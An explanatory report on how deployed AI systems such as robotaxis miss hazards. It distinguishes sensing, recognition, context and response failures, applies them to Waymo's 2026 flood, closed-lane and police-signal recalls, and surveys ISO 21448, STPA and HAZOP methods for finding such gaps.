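# When an AI system's inputs miss a hazard: assurance, testing and monitoring for vehicles, robots and other deployed systems

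## What an AI system's inputs can leave out

An AI system that drives a car, moves a robot or advises a doctor works from sensor readings, stored data and instructions. These inputs can leave out a fact that determines which action is safe. Better software may then be no help, because nothing in the inputs distinguishes the safe case from the dangerous one. For example, a road's grip can change a great deal while the view through the windscreen hardly changes.

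Consider a car travelling at 50 km/h on a winter road that looks wet. The shine on the asphalt may be water, or it may be thin ice. Stopping depends on grip, the peak friction coefficient between tyre and road, written μ: the largest braking force divided by the load on the tyre. To stop, the brakes must remove the car's kinetic energy, ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. On a level road the tyres can supply a force of at most μmg, where g is gravitational acceleration (9.81 m/s²), so over a distance d they remove at most μmgd. Setting the two equal makes the mass cancel:

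d = v² / (2μg)

At 50 km/h, v is 13.9 m/s. The car needs about 14 m to stop with μ = 0.7, a plausible figure for a road with good grip, and about 98 m with μ = 0.1, a plausible figure for ice. Both distances are best cases because they assume the tyres stay at peak friction until the car stops. They also exclude reaction time, which adds another 14 m for every second before braking begins.

A camera image of a road may be almost the same with or without black ice, which is a thin, transparent layer on dark asphalt. Handwerk (2026), in *What is black ice?*, advises drivers to look for patches that appear a little shinier or wetter than the surrounding pavement, but not to count on spotting every one. A thermometer on the car cannot rule out black ice, since the pavement can be colder than the air. A dry forecast cannot rule it out either, because freezing fog can also form black ice, according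 to the US National Weather Service. Water and ice have similar refractive indices, so an instrument that separates them by polarised light needs very precise mounting, according to *Current Non-Contact Road Surface Condition Detection Schemes and Technical Challenges*. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Radar-Based Road Surface Classification Using Range-Fast Fourier Transform Learning Models*, cite 3,944 black-ice accidents in South Korea between 2019 and 2023, with 95 deaths, and attribute the high risk mainly to how hard the ice is to see.

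If two situations produce the same inputs, a system with a fixed decision rule will act the same way in both. Sometimes one action is safe in both, and the designer can choose it. A car doing 19 km/h at μ = 0.1 stops in the same 14 m that a car doing 50 km/h needs at μ = 0.7, so a low speed is safe on both water and ice, but the car would have to crawl along every wet road in winter. Where no action is safe in both situations, the rule must fail in at least one. More training data of the same sort will not help, because the new examples pair the same inputs with conflicting right answers. Real inputs are seldom identical, but a system can use the difference between them only if it is large enough to detect despite noise, dirt and darkness.

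### Where the information can be lost

*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes such systems as a sense-plan-act loop, a function that takes in sensor data and produces actions, usually with the help of some internal state. Information about ice on a road has to pass through several stages of that loop before it can affect a car's speed. A sensor converts light, heat or a radio echo into a signal. Recognition software turns the signal into a number or a label, such as "wet road". The system combines this with stored or received maps, messages, earlier observations and other information, and a planner then picks a speed and a path.

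A *safety-relevant condition* is a fact about the world that changes which action is safe, such as ice on the road. Information about it can be lost at four points before a decision is made. The invented cases below all use the same icy bridge and differ only in where the loss occurs.

A *sensing gap* exists when no sensor on the system responds to a condition well enough to distinguish safe from unsafe. For example, a car with only an ordinary camera and an air thermometer may get the same readings from a wet bridge as from a frozen one. No software could then detect the ice from those readings.

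In a *recognition failure*, the sensor data show the condition but the software does not identify it. For example, a network might label thick, white ice on a bridge as wet asphalt, even though the ice is clearly visible in the image, because its training images included few frozen bridges.

In a *context gap*, the condition could be known from records, instructions, other parties or earlier observations, but it is absent from the inputs when the system decides. Suppose another car from the same fleet slid on the bridge an hour ago and reported it. The report is stored on a server, but nothing sends it to the planner of the car now approaching.

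In the remaining case, *response failure*, the system identifies the condition but still acts unsafely. For example, the car's software reports ice with high confidence, but the planner sets its speed from the posted limit alone and holds 50 km/h.

These failures need different repairs. A sensing gap calls for another sensor or a limit on use, and a recognition failure calls for better models or training data. A context gap calls for a source of the missing information, and a response failure calls for a change to the planner. A new sensor would not help the car whose planner ignores ice. An event such as a robotaxi collision does not by itself show which of these failures occurred, and more than one may have.

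The hardest distinction to draw is between a sensing gap and a recognition failure, because the pixels may contain a faint trace of ice that no one has found a way to extract. One way to investigate is to keep the data fixed and change the software. *Multi-Agent Visual-Language Reasoning for Comprehensive Highway Scene Understanding* (2025) gives a small example, using a model that answers questions about road video. Given a short prompt, the model made a hasty judgement of a flooded highway. When a longer prompt directed it to check for standing water and the behaviour of vehicles, it identified the flooding from the spray behind their tyres, which showed that the video contained the necessary evidence. This is a single example, and a failed attempt would prove less than a successful one, because a better model might still find the evidence.

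Ojala and Seppänen (2023), in *Lightweight Regression Model with Prediction Interval Estimation*, describe optical sensors that use infrared reflections to distinguish water, ice and snow, though they judge these generally too expensive for consumer cars. A sensing gap therefore depends on the vehicle's equipment, not on what a person could see, and one car may have a gap on a road where another does not.

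*Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (Kingston, 2018) illustrates missing context with a driver who slows down near a school because the school day is about to end and children may run out from behind parked cars. Kingston argues that an automated car would not slow down without a specific rule or a set of general rules about hazardous places. He attributes this to AI systems' lack of general knowledge, a criticism that is somewhat weaker now that language models have a good deal of it. But the closing time of a particular school is not general knowledge, so someone has to supply it before the car gets there.

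Training data can lack the same information as the system's inputs. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *muSync-GS*, which presents a method for generating driving videos, that tyre–road friction is rarely easy to obtain from ordinary driving datasets. A model trained on such data gets many images of wet roads but little information about how slippery they were.

### Dangerous with every component working

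A simulation in *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* (2026) shows that a controller can fail even when no part of it is faulty. The 2,411 m test track starts with a 23 m dry patch, followed by five sections with friction coefficients from 0.3 to 0.8. One of the controllers tested plans ahead using a model of the car with the friction coefficient fixed at 0.6, a moderate assumption for wet roads. It crashed 262 m along the track. It had calculated commands for a coefficient of 0.6, but part of the track had half that. The simulation doesn't measure how often real cars crash this way.

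Car makers deal with the two sources of danger under two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262 covers *functional safety*, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Such malfunctions include a failed chip, or a programming error that makes the brake controller depart from its specification. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers hazards that remain when those faults are absent. According to its introduction, the ISO 26262 series "assumes that the intended functionality is safe", an assumption that fails for the car on the ice.

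ISO 21448 calls the underlying weaknesses functional insufficiencies. They can be in the specification, such as a missing requirement for the car to find out about ice, or in the system's performance. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives the example of a camera system that cannot pick out an obstacle in certain light. The standard also covers communication with a back office where it can affect the vehicle's decisions and lead to a hazard, so a missing fleet report can count as a functional insufficiency, just as a missing sensor can.

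An insufficiency in a system may cause no hazardous behaviour for years. A *triggering condition* is a circumstance that makes the insufficiency cause such behaviour, without any component breaking. Whether a circumstance is a triggering condition depends on the system as well as the world. Ice is relevant to the safety of every car, but it is a triggering condition only for a car with an insufficiency that ice can expose. A car that measured the low grip in time and slowed down would cross an icy bridge without trouble.

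*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) divides sensor problems between two safety standards. Hardware, calibration and software faults fall mainly under ISO 26262, while dirt on a radar cover and scattering by airborne droplets fall under ISO 21448. Some problems involve both. For example, a cracked lens is a hardware fault, but the harm may come from moisture that condenses inside it on a cold morning.

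*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects to having two frameworks, arguing that engineers must spend extra effort coordinating the two sets of activities and that ISO 21448 is vague about how to turn an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into a performance target for each component. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, but defends treating them separately because they need different measures. The criticism about extra paperwork seems fair, but the separate category is useful for missing inputs, because an engineer who compares a car with its specification will not find a missing grip measurement if the specification doesn't require one.

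### Limits, checks, fallbacks and arguments

The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which a system's makers designed it to operate, which may include road types, speeds, times of day and weather. If a car cannot handle ice, its maker can exclude icy roads from the ODD, which is honest and often sensible. But the exclusion protects people only if someone or something can determine that the road is icy. Otherwise the car can leave its ODD without any signal.

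A *runtime monitor* is a separate check that runs during operation and can warn, restrict or stop the system. It can be as simple as a light barrier that shuts a machine down (Adler and Klaes, 2022, *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*). Shared inputs are a bigger concern than simplicity, because a monitor that reads only the camera image the driving software relies on has the same sensing gap as that software.

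The *fallback* is what the system does when it can no longer continue safely as planned, such as slowing down, pulling over or handing control to a person. Handing over is not always possible, since emergency braking, as Rueß and Burton observe, must work faster than any human can react. Stopping can also be risky. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) simulated remotely driven cars that brake suddenly when the connection drops, and found a non-negligible probability that the vehicle behind would run into them. Under ISO 21448, a fallback that cannot deal safely with foreseeable situations can be an insufficiency of specification.

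An *assurance case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It breaks a main claim into smaller claims and states the assumptions behind each step. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers near a machine. The claim that it detects them holds only if their body heat reaches the camera through their clothes, so the manufacturer may have to restrict what they wear. If the assurance case states this assumption, a site manager can check what workers are wearing before the camera misses someone in a thick insulated coat.

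### The order of work

The first step is to list the conditions that change which action is safe, before asking what the sensors can detect. A list that starts from the sensors will tend to include only what they can detect. The car's list should include ice under a film of water, even if nobody yet has a way to detect it.

The next step is to measure how well, and how early, the available inputs separate safe conditions from unsafe ones. Timing can be decisive. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026) notes that maximum friction can be observed only at the limits of tyre grip, which is late for a car already approaching a junction. Engineers can then use the results to choose a response, such as a new sensor, a data link, a lower speed or a narrower ODD. If they choose the response first, they may end up with a rule such as "slow down on ice" and no way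 to apply it.

The next step is testing, for which ISO 21448 offers an established path. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) traces it from the operational design domain (ODD) to triggering conditions, then to concrete test scenarios with pass and fail criteria for the vehicle's behaviour. Monitoring continues after release because no team will have listed every hazard. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that ISO 21448 requires a process for monitoring vehicles in the field.

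The assurance case is completed last because it needs the results of all this work, though a sensible team drafts its claims early to find out what evidence they will need. If the system later meets a hazard that nobody listed, such as a new kind of ice during a winter in service, the team must correct the list and every claim that depended on it.

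## Working out from an incident where the information was lost

After an incident, an investigator can look for where information was lost by asking four questions in order. Did a sensor respond to the condition? Did the software identify it? Did the planner have the information when it decided? Did the planner then act safely? A "no" to the first question points to a sensing gap, to the second a recognition failure, to the third a context gap, and to the fourth a response failure.

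An investigation that stops at the first fault may miss a second. A car that missed a "road closed" sign might have driven on even if it had read the sign. Investigators can check this by replaying the recorded drive in simulation with the missing information added by hand. If the simulated car stops, better recognition would have prevented the incident. If it drives on, the planner also needs repair.

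Working out where the information was lost requires the sensor recordings, the software's list of what it had identified, the planner's inputs and the plan it produced. The company running the vehicle holds these records. Outsiders usually have a few sentences that the company wrote afterwards, but these can still be informative. In 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported several safety defects to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and sometimes described what a car had detected before it went wrong. Each defect led to a recall, but no car had to go back to a dealer because Waymo owns the fleet and could change the software or restrict where the cars drove.

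### Floodwater that the car had detected

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit and kept going. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo describes the general defect as that, on higher-speed roads, its cars may slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that they may be unable to cross.

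On this account, a sensor responded to the water, the software identified it, and the information reached the planner, since the car slowed. The planner then chose the wrong action, which makes this a response failure. A better water sensor alone would not have prevented it.

Shorter accounts make the event look like a sensing problem. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), describes software that may allow a car to slow and then drive into standing water. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* refers to a software issue that led some cars to drive into standing water. Both are accurate, but neither mentions that the car had detected the flood.

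One of the diagnosis's two weak points is the word "potentially", which suggests that the car had not established how deep the water was. It may have been unable to sense the depth, which is hard to judge from the surface. But it could have chosen better without knowing the depth. Stopping short keeps the car out of the water however deep it is, while slowing down helps only if the car can get through. On a wet road that may be icy, by contrast, a low enough speed is safe whether or not there is ice.

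The other weak point is timing. A car travelling at 40 mph needs about 33 m to brake to a stop on a wet road, assuming a friction coefficient of 0.5, plus the distance it covers before braking. If the software had identified the flood only 20 m ahead, the car could have slowed but not stopped, and the fault would be late recognition. Waymo did not give the distance, but its description of the defect is more consistent with the planner treating floodwater as something to drive through slowly than with the car running out of room.

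The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. None of this corrected the planner's reaction to water. Safety now depended on predicting which roads were likely to flood, and a local downpour or a blocked drain could make that prediction wrong.

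In May, Waymo paused service in Texas and in Atlanta, Georgia, because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The April restriction had evidently not kept every car out of floods. The weather controls may have failed to predict the water, in which case better forecasts would help. Better forecasts would not help if the cars were instead on slower streets, which the restriction did not cover.

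The recall report may also omit an earlier case. Traffic Technology Today reports that someone had to pull another empty Waymo car from high water on 4 April, but Waymo's chronology for the recall begins on 20 April. Outsiders cannot tell whether the earlier car had the same fault, because they don't know whether it had detected the water.

On 11 May NHTSA told Waymo that it had not yet described the final remedy and must file an amended report. In November Waymo was still dealing with floods by keeping cars off the road. After several cars stalled in heavy rain in San Francisco, it halted service there for a day, then paused it again on 23 November ahead of storms and unusually high tides. The Los Angeles Times does not explain the stalls. The cars may have correctly refused to enter water or been damaged by it, so the stalls do not show whether the April fault persisted. Pausing service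 keeps cars out of floods whatever the fault is, but it does not change the planner.

A lasting repair would make the planner stop or turn back when the software reports water the car may be unable to cross. Engineers could start testing that change in simulation with correctly labelled floods, since detection did not fail on 20 April. They would still need to test separately whether the car detects other floods early enough.

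### Closed lanes that the cars entered

The closed-lane incidents are harder to diagnose because Waymo gave more than one cause. Waymo stated in the 17 June version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars may enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. It attributed this to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. The first is a response failure and the second is a recognition failure, and the "and/or" leaves open which of them affected any particular car.

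The Phoenix events point to a recognition failure, since one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs without recognising them. But Waymo also describes the construction zones as "pre-planned", so somebody knew about them before the cars arrived. A current list of closed ramps could have kept the cars away even if their software could not read the signs. So the events probably also involved a context gap, unless the cars had such a list and failed to use it.

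On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed this both to failures to recognise the closures and to poor decisions after recognising them. For example, a car might fail to see that a row of cones closed the lane, or it might identify the closure and still move into the lane to avoid a slow lorry. Only the first failure would call for better recognition, but the tyre marks would not show which had occurred.

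Waymo's remedy covered all these possibilities. In an amended report to NHTSA on 2 July, the company listed software changes that improve recognition of construction zones, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow a car that may already be inside one. Operational changes deal with planned closures and let remote staff give more help to a car that has entered one. A broad fix is sensible if several faults contributed, or if Waymo could not tell which mattered most, but it makes it hard to tell from later results which part worked.

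Waymo updated its fleet between 16 and 29 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. On 29 July, Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported the return. In the autumn, its cars again entered closed lanes, and on 19 November Waymo filed another recall, 26E086. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives the incident counts from that filing and puts the number of vehicles at 4,488. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

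| Dates in 2026 | Incidents in Waymo's filings | Waymo's next step |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the response to closures |
| 18 May | 7, in the Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Narrowed the conditions for freeway driving on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Added further restrictions on 10 and 11 November |

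The table shows 13 incidents over 38 days in spring and 11 over 40 days in autumn, so the June remedy did not end the problem. These figures do not show whether the risk per mile fell, because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period, its fleet grew, and it added freeway service in Austin in September. The November recall also covers closed lanes in general, while the June recall covered construction zones. The spring total may be incomplete, since Waymo wrote that it had considered "these and other events".

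*Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, gives some indication of the cause in the autumn. According to its summary, eight cars failed to correctly identify lanes closed by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles. That would be a recognition failure, which part of the June software was meant to correct. But the newspaper took its account from another outlet, Carscoops, so its exact wording is not strong evidence.

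On 11 November, before Waymo had a remedy for the November recall, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the department called the operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. The department cited an incident on 5 November in which three cars entered a construction zone, and another the next day in San Francisco involving highway patrol cars. Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in all its markets the same day as the ban but continued testing with people behind the wheel.

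The incident on 6 November involved a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back traffic while a crew clears a hazard. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a Waymo car edging towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitating. Officers closed the gap, and the car returned to its lane. The hesitation suggests that the software had at least detected the patrol cars, but it does not show whether the software recognised that together they had closed the road.

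A list of planned closures would not have helped, because officers had stopped the traffic to deal with debris. The June software improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A traffic break is not a construction zone, so that improvement may not have applied. If the software failed to recognize the closure, Waymo would need to train it to recognize what a line of patrol cars means; otherwise, Waymo would need to change how the planner treats gaps in the line.

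### An officer hidden by cross-traffic

Waymo's other recall of 19 November, 26E087, concerns intersections where police direct traffic by hand. It followed a crash on 8 May. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped fully at the line, according to TecnoAndroid's account of the filing, *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. Cross-traffic then hid the officer. When the intersection looked clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, AutoSpies reports.

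The car had detected, recognised and obeyed the officer's signal, so the fault came later. Tiền Phong reports Waymo's finding that the system did not adequately maintain the officer's command while the officer was temporarily out of view. The command was still in force, since an order to stop still applies when a passing lorry hides the person who gave it.

If the software discarded the command once the officer disappeared, the crash resulted from a context gap. AutoSpies suggests this in writing that the car apparently "forgot" the instruction, but that is the site's own interpretation.

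Other designs could have produced the same crash. The software might have kept the command but given it less weight over time, until the clear intersection outweighed it. Or it might have kept the command at full weight while the planner followed a rule that let the car go once cross-traffic had passed. That would be a response failure, since the planner would have had the information it needed. Waymo's reported finding favours a context gap but does not rule out these alternatives, so the label should be provisional.

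The diagnosis also depends on which document a reader finds. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a report that Waymo submitted in May about a collision in Austin, Texas, where police were directing traffic. This is probably the same crash, although the published copy does not show the exact day. The Waymo car stopped, then entered the intersection after cross-traffic cleared. An officer had directed a passenger car into the intersection from another road, and the two vehicles collided even though the Waymo car had slowed to yield. Nobody reported an injury, but both vehicles needed towing.

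The May report does not mention a stop signal to the Waymo car or a hidden officer. Someone who read only that report might conclude that the software had not recognised that police were in control, and might recommend more training on hand signals. The accounts of the November filing suggest a problem with memory instead. Waymo marked the Austin crash as within the system's ODD, so the stated limits on use did not exclude the situation.

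If the problem was memory, the repair has to specify when a command ends. The car can crash in the same way again if it cancels the command whenever it loses sight of the officer, but it will block the road after the officer has left if it never cancels the command. One possible rule is to keep the command in force until an officer gives a new signal or remote staff confirm that police are no longer directing traffic. Waymo began sending out its update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, but the press accounts do not describe the rule it adopted.

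### What the public reports cannot settle

Waymo left the space for describing the cause blank in its federal recall reports on flooding and construction zones, so readers have to infer the cause from the description of the defect and the chronology. NHTSA's classification is too broad to help. Its letter on the construction-zone recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), lists the affected component as self-driving software, which includes recognition, memory and planning.

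The word "detected" could mean that a car identified deep water with high confidence from 100 m away, or that it assigned a small probability to water just before reaching it. The flood report contains neither a distance nor a confidence figure. An investigator with the recordings could find both, and could also find when the planner received the warning.

The DMV placed the three-car construction incident on 5 November, while press accounts of Waymo's filing list three incidents on 9 November. These may be separate events, with the earlier one included among the eight incidents up to 6 November, or one event with two dates. The date matters for judging Waymo's restriction of 6 November, because entries on 9 November would show that it had failed within three days, whereas entries on 5 November would have happened before it began.

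The design of the software may make some questions harder to answer, even with full access. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, the safety researcher Koopman asks whether fixes are hard to get working because of a switch to end-to-end machine learning. In an end-to-end system, one trained model turns sensor data into a driving plan, so there may be no separate list of identified objects to inspect. Engineers would then have to alter the recorded inputs and see how the plan changes. For example, they could make a row of cones more visible in a recording and check whether the new plan keeps the car out of the lane.

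### Checking that a fix has worked

Koopman's main criticism is that the failures of Waymo's quick fixes cast doubt on how the company validates them. He also asks why Waymo did not report those fixes as recalls from the start, since it later acknowledged the underlying faults as safety defects. The repeated flood and construction-zone incidents support his concern about validation. So does NHTSA's investigation of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. The Straits Times reports that most of those violations came after the company said it had deployed a remedy. None of this shows that Waymo skipped any particular test, and a company may need to act before it fully understands a fault. But a quick restriction should count as temporary until tests show that the fault itself is gone.

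A period without reported incidents is weak evidence that a fault is gone. The autumn counts begin on 1 October, 14 weeks after Waymo began returning to freeways. Either there were no earlier incidents and the quiet summer misleadingly suggested success, or there were some and the published count is incomplete. Waymo maintains that its cars cause far fewer injuries than comparable human drivers, but such an average does not show whether a particular fault remains.

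Tests matched to the diagnosis would be more informative. Engineers can test recognition by replaying recordings of closures the software has not seen before and checking whether and how early it identifies them. They can test the response by supplying a correctly identified closure and adding a competing hazard, such as a lorry braking ahead. They can test for a context gap by removing a planned closure from the car's map, or hiding an officer after a stop signal, and seeing what the car does. A car that passes only the recognition test could still drive into a closed lane.

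California's conditions for lifting its restriction cover part of this. CBS News reports that the DMV will review the case once Waymo provides evidence that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Waymo's cars were still off freeways on 30 November, according to Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026).

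## Listing the conditions that matter and tracing them to inputs

Waymo learned how its cars handled floods, closed lanes and hidden officers from incidents on public roads. A development team can find some such gaps before release by starting from a harmful outcome and working back to the inputs. In an invented example, a driverless delivery van approaches a shaded bridge at 50 km/h on a cold morning. The harmful outcome is a collision on the bridge, and the normal action is to hold speed and stay in lane. The team first lists the conditions that would make the normal action unsafe, such as ice on the bridge or a closed lane.

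For each condition, the team then asks which input can detect it, at what range and with what delay, and how that input could be wrong. An input that looks adequate may have too short a range or too long a delay. The van's wheel-speed sensors can detect ice, because a braked wheel that loses grip slows down faster than the van does, but only once the wheels are on the ice. For ice with μ = 0.1, the van should slow to 19 km/h, from which it can stop in 14 m. Slowing to that speed takes about 17 m on an approach road with μ = 0.5, but 84 m on the ice itself. A one-second delay adds 14 m. The van must therefore detect the ice at least 31 m before the bridge, which its wheel-speed sensors cannot do.

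An input can also arrive in time and be wrong. For example, a message about a closed lane may refer to the opposite carriageway.

The hardest part is producing the list of conditions. Three established methods start from different places, so they tend to find different things.

### Searching for triggering conditions

Clause 7 of ISO 21448 requires developers to identify a system's functional insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them, and clause 8 covers changes that reduce any unacceptable risk, according to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026). The standard's suggested ways to find these insufficiencies and conditions include examining the system's operational design domain (ODD), architecture, algorithms and extreme parameter values, as well as experience with similar systems.

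In *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, Conrad and Schildbach (2024) studied a planner for German motorways that predicts the car's motion over the next 6 seconds, chooses a path, and repeats this every 50 milliseconds. They identified 40 triggering conditions and 14 functional insufficiencies. Examining the ODD reminded them that German drivers in a traffic jam move aside to form a corridor for ambulances, which the planner could not do. Examining the architecture showed that the planner ignored vehicles close behind, so sudden braking could cause a rear-end collision. Going through German warning signs led them to list oil spills, which the car cannot detect.

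Some of these conditions become more dangerous in combination. Conrad and Schildbach point out that above a certain speed the car cannot stop within the planner's 6-second horizon, so it could hit a stationary queue that was just beyond that horizon. That speed depends on grip (μ), because stopping from speed v takes v/(μg). A car doing 130 km/h can stop in 6 seconds only if μ is at least 0.61. At μ = 0.15, the lowest value in the planner's ODD, a car can stop in that time only from 32 km/h or less.

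This kind of search is good at finding extreme values and unusual events on the road. It was weaker here at finding problems with the planner's inputs, because the initial specification assumes that other modules deliver accurate information. That assumption conflicts with the undetectable oil spill on the list, since no module could report the correct grip on oil it cannot detect. Conrad and Schildbach considered ten of the standard's general methods relevant but applied only six, leaving out the analysis of interfaces, which might have exposed the conflict. They acknowledge that they could not always tell whether a condition would affect the planner or another part of the car.

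### Asking what the controller has to know

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from decisions. The analyst draws the system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback, then looks for contexts in which giving or not giving a command would be unsafe. The *STPA Handbook* lists four types of unsafe control: the controller fails to give a command, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or too late. For example, it would be unsafe if the van's planner did not command it to slow down before an icy bridge.

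The analyst then asks what the controller would have to believe to act this way. STPA uses the term *process model* for a controller's beliefs about the world, and the handbook gives four reasons why these may not match reality:

- The controller receives wrong information.
- It receives correct information but misinterprets or ignores it.
- The information arrives late or never arrives.
- The design contains no source for the information.

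Before anyone has chosen the sensors, a team can use the same reasoning to work out which inputs a design needs. In the handbook's example, an aircraft brake controller must pulse the brakes during a skid, so it needs feedback such as wheel speeds to detect the skid. The van's planner must slow the van before a slippery bridge, so it needs information about the grip on the bridge before the van gets there. If nobody can name an input that provides this information, the team has found a gap.

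STPA also draws attention to sensors that are accurate but measure the wrong thing. In September 1993, an Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw on a wet runway in a crosswind. According to slides by Thomas (2018), the aircraft's braking systems depended on evidence that it had landed, including a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The crosswind brought one side down first, and the wheels hydroplaned, sliding on a film of water. The wheel brakes did not work for 4 seconds, and the reverse thrusters did not work for 9. Two people died and 51 were seriously injured, although the software had worked as designed. Airbus later lowered the load threshold to 2 tons.

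STPA is particularly useful for finding missing context. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) lists missing or wrong communication with another controller as a possible cause of an unsafe command. For example, a road authority might close a lane without telling the van. The handbook also recommends considering a controller's beliefs about earlier states, so an analyst might ask whether the van still has a police officer's order to stop in memory.

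The method helps less with physical detail. The handbook notes that a diagram of controllers does not typically show physical relationships, such as how close two components are. Such a diagram also would not show that a bridge can freeze before the road on either side. The handbook's list of reasons an aircraft might not register its landing includes hydroplaning, but an analyst who had never heard of hydroplaning could easily leave it out.

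### Following light through a vision system

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) uses short prompts to help analysts imagine what could go wrong. The process industries developed the method in the 1970s, according to *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016). Analysts combine a parameter, such as the flow through a pipe, with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse".

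*CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) applied the method to computer vision. They followed information from a light source, through the air and off objects, into the camera's optics and electronics, and then into the algorithm. They divided this path into seven locations with 52 parameters and combined each parameter with 17 guide words. Working through the 884 combinations took a year and produced 947 distinct entries, since a combination could have more than one meaning. For example, the guide word "where else", applied to the position or direction of light, suggests light that reaches the sensor from an unexpected direction. On the van's route, that could be low sun reflected from a wet bridge.

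Zendel and colleagues then tested six algorithms that estimate distance by comparing images from two cameras. The algorithms performed worse at the listed hazards than on average. This is good evidence that the entries describe real difficulties, but it doesn't show how many the list omits.

CV-HAZOP finds optical problems that an analyst using STPA might cover with a single line such as "camera gives wrong information". But it covers only information that light can carry. Its model assumes that the scene contains everything the system needs to know, and defines a hazard as anything that causes information to be lost on the way from the scene to the system. If ice and water look the same to the camera, the light never carried information about grip, so none is lost. The analysts could therefore go through all 884 combinations without mentioning grip. They would also have no reason to mention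 worn tyres, which the camera does not see.

Adding a second optical sensor may leave many of the same hazards in place. In *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (2023), Zendel, Huemer and colleagues carried out a HAZOP for lidar, which measures distance with laser light. They found that cameras and lidar share many risk factors, including transparent objects, because the two sensors work in overlapping ways.

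Other analysts have adapted guide words to different inputs. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities* (2022) offers a general set for perception, though most of its examples use optical sensors. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes SHARD, a method for studying data that passes between software functions. One SHARD guide word is "value", meaning that the data are wrong. An analyst applying it to the van's messages about road works might consider a message that names the wrong lane.

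A team could reasonably start with STPA to identify what information the van needs, then use guide words to examine how each input could fail to provide it. The ISO 21448 search can add unusual events and extreme values. A small team that can use only one method should probably choose STPA, because a detailed study of the camera will not help when the van needs information that the camera cannot record.

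### Conditions the vehicle cannot measure

An ODD taxonomy is a standard catalogue of the conditions in which an automated vehicle might operate. It helps a team notice categories it might otherwise forget. Conrad and Schildbach use a layered road model from one such taxonomy, ISO 34503. They place the road's shape and surface in the first layer, signs and barriers in the second, and temporary changes such as construction sites in the third. A team that works through the third layer has to consider how information about a lane that closed this morning will reach the van.

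A taxonomy can mislead a team that writes a condition into the ODD that the vehicle cannot measure. Conrad and Schildbach's initial ODD allows friction coefficients from 0.15 to 1.2. The planner's specification assumes that another module supplies an accurate coefficient every 50 milliseconds, along with a maximum error, Δμ, but it does not identify a sensor to measure friction.

A supplier can legitimately develop a component this way, because ISO 21448 allows it to state assumptions that the car maker must later check. But the car maker may mistake a friction limit in the ODD for evidence that the car can measure friction.

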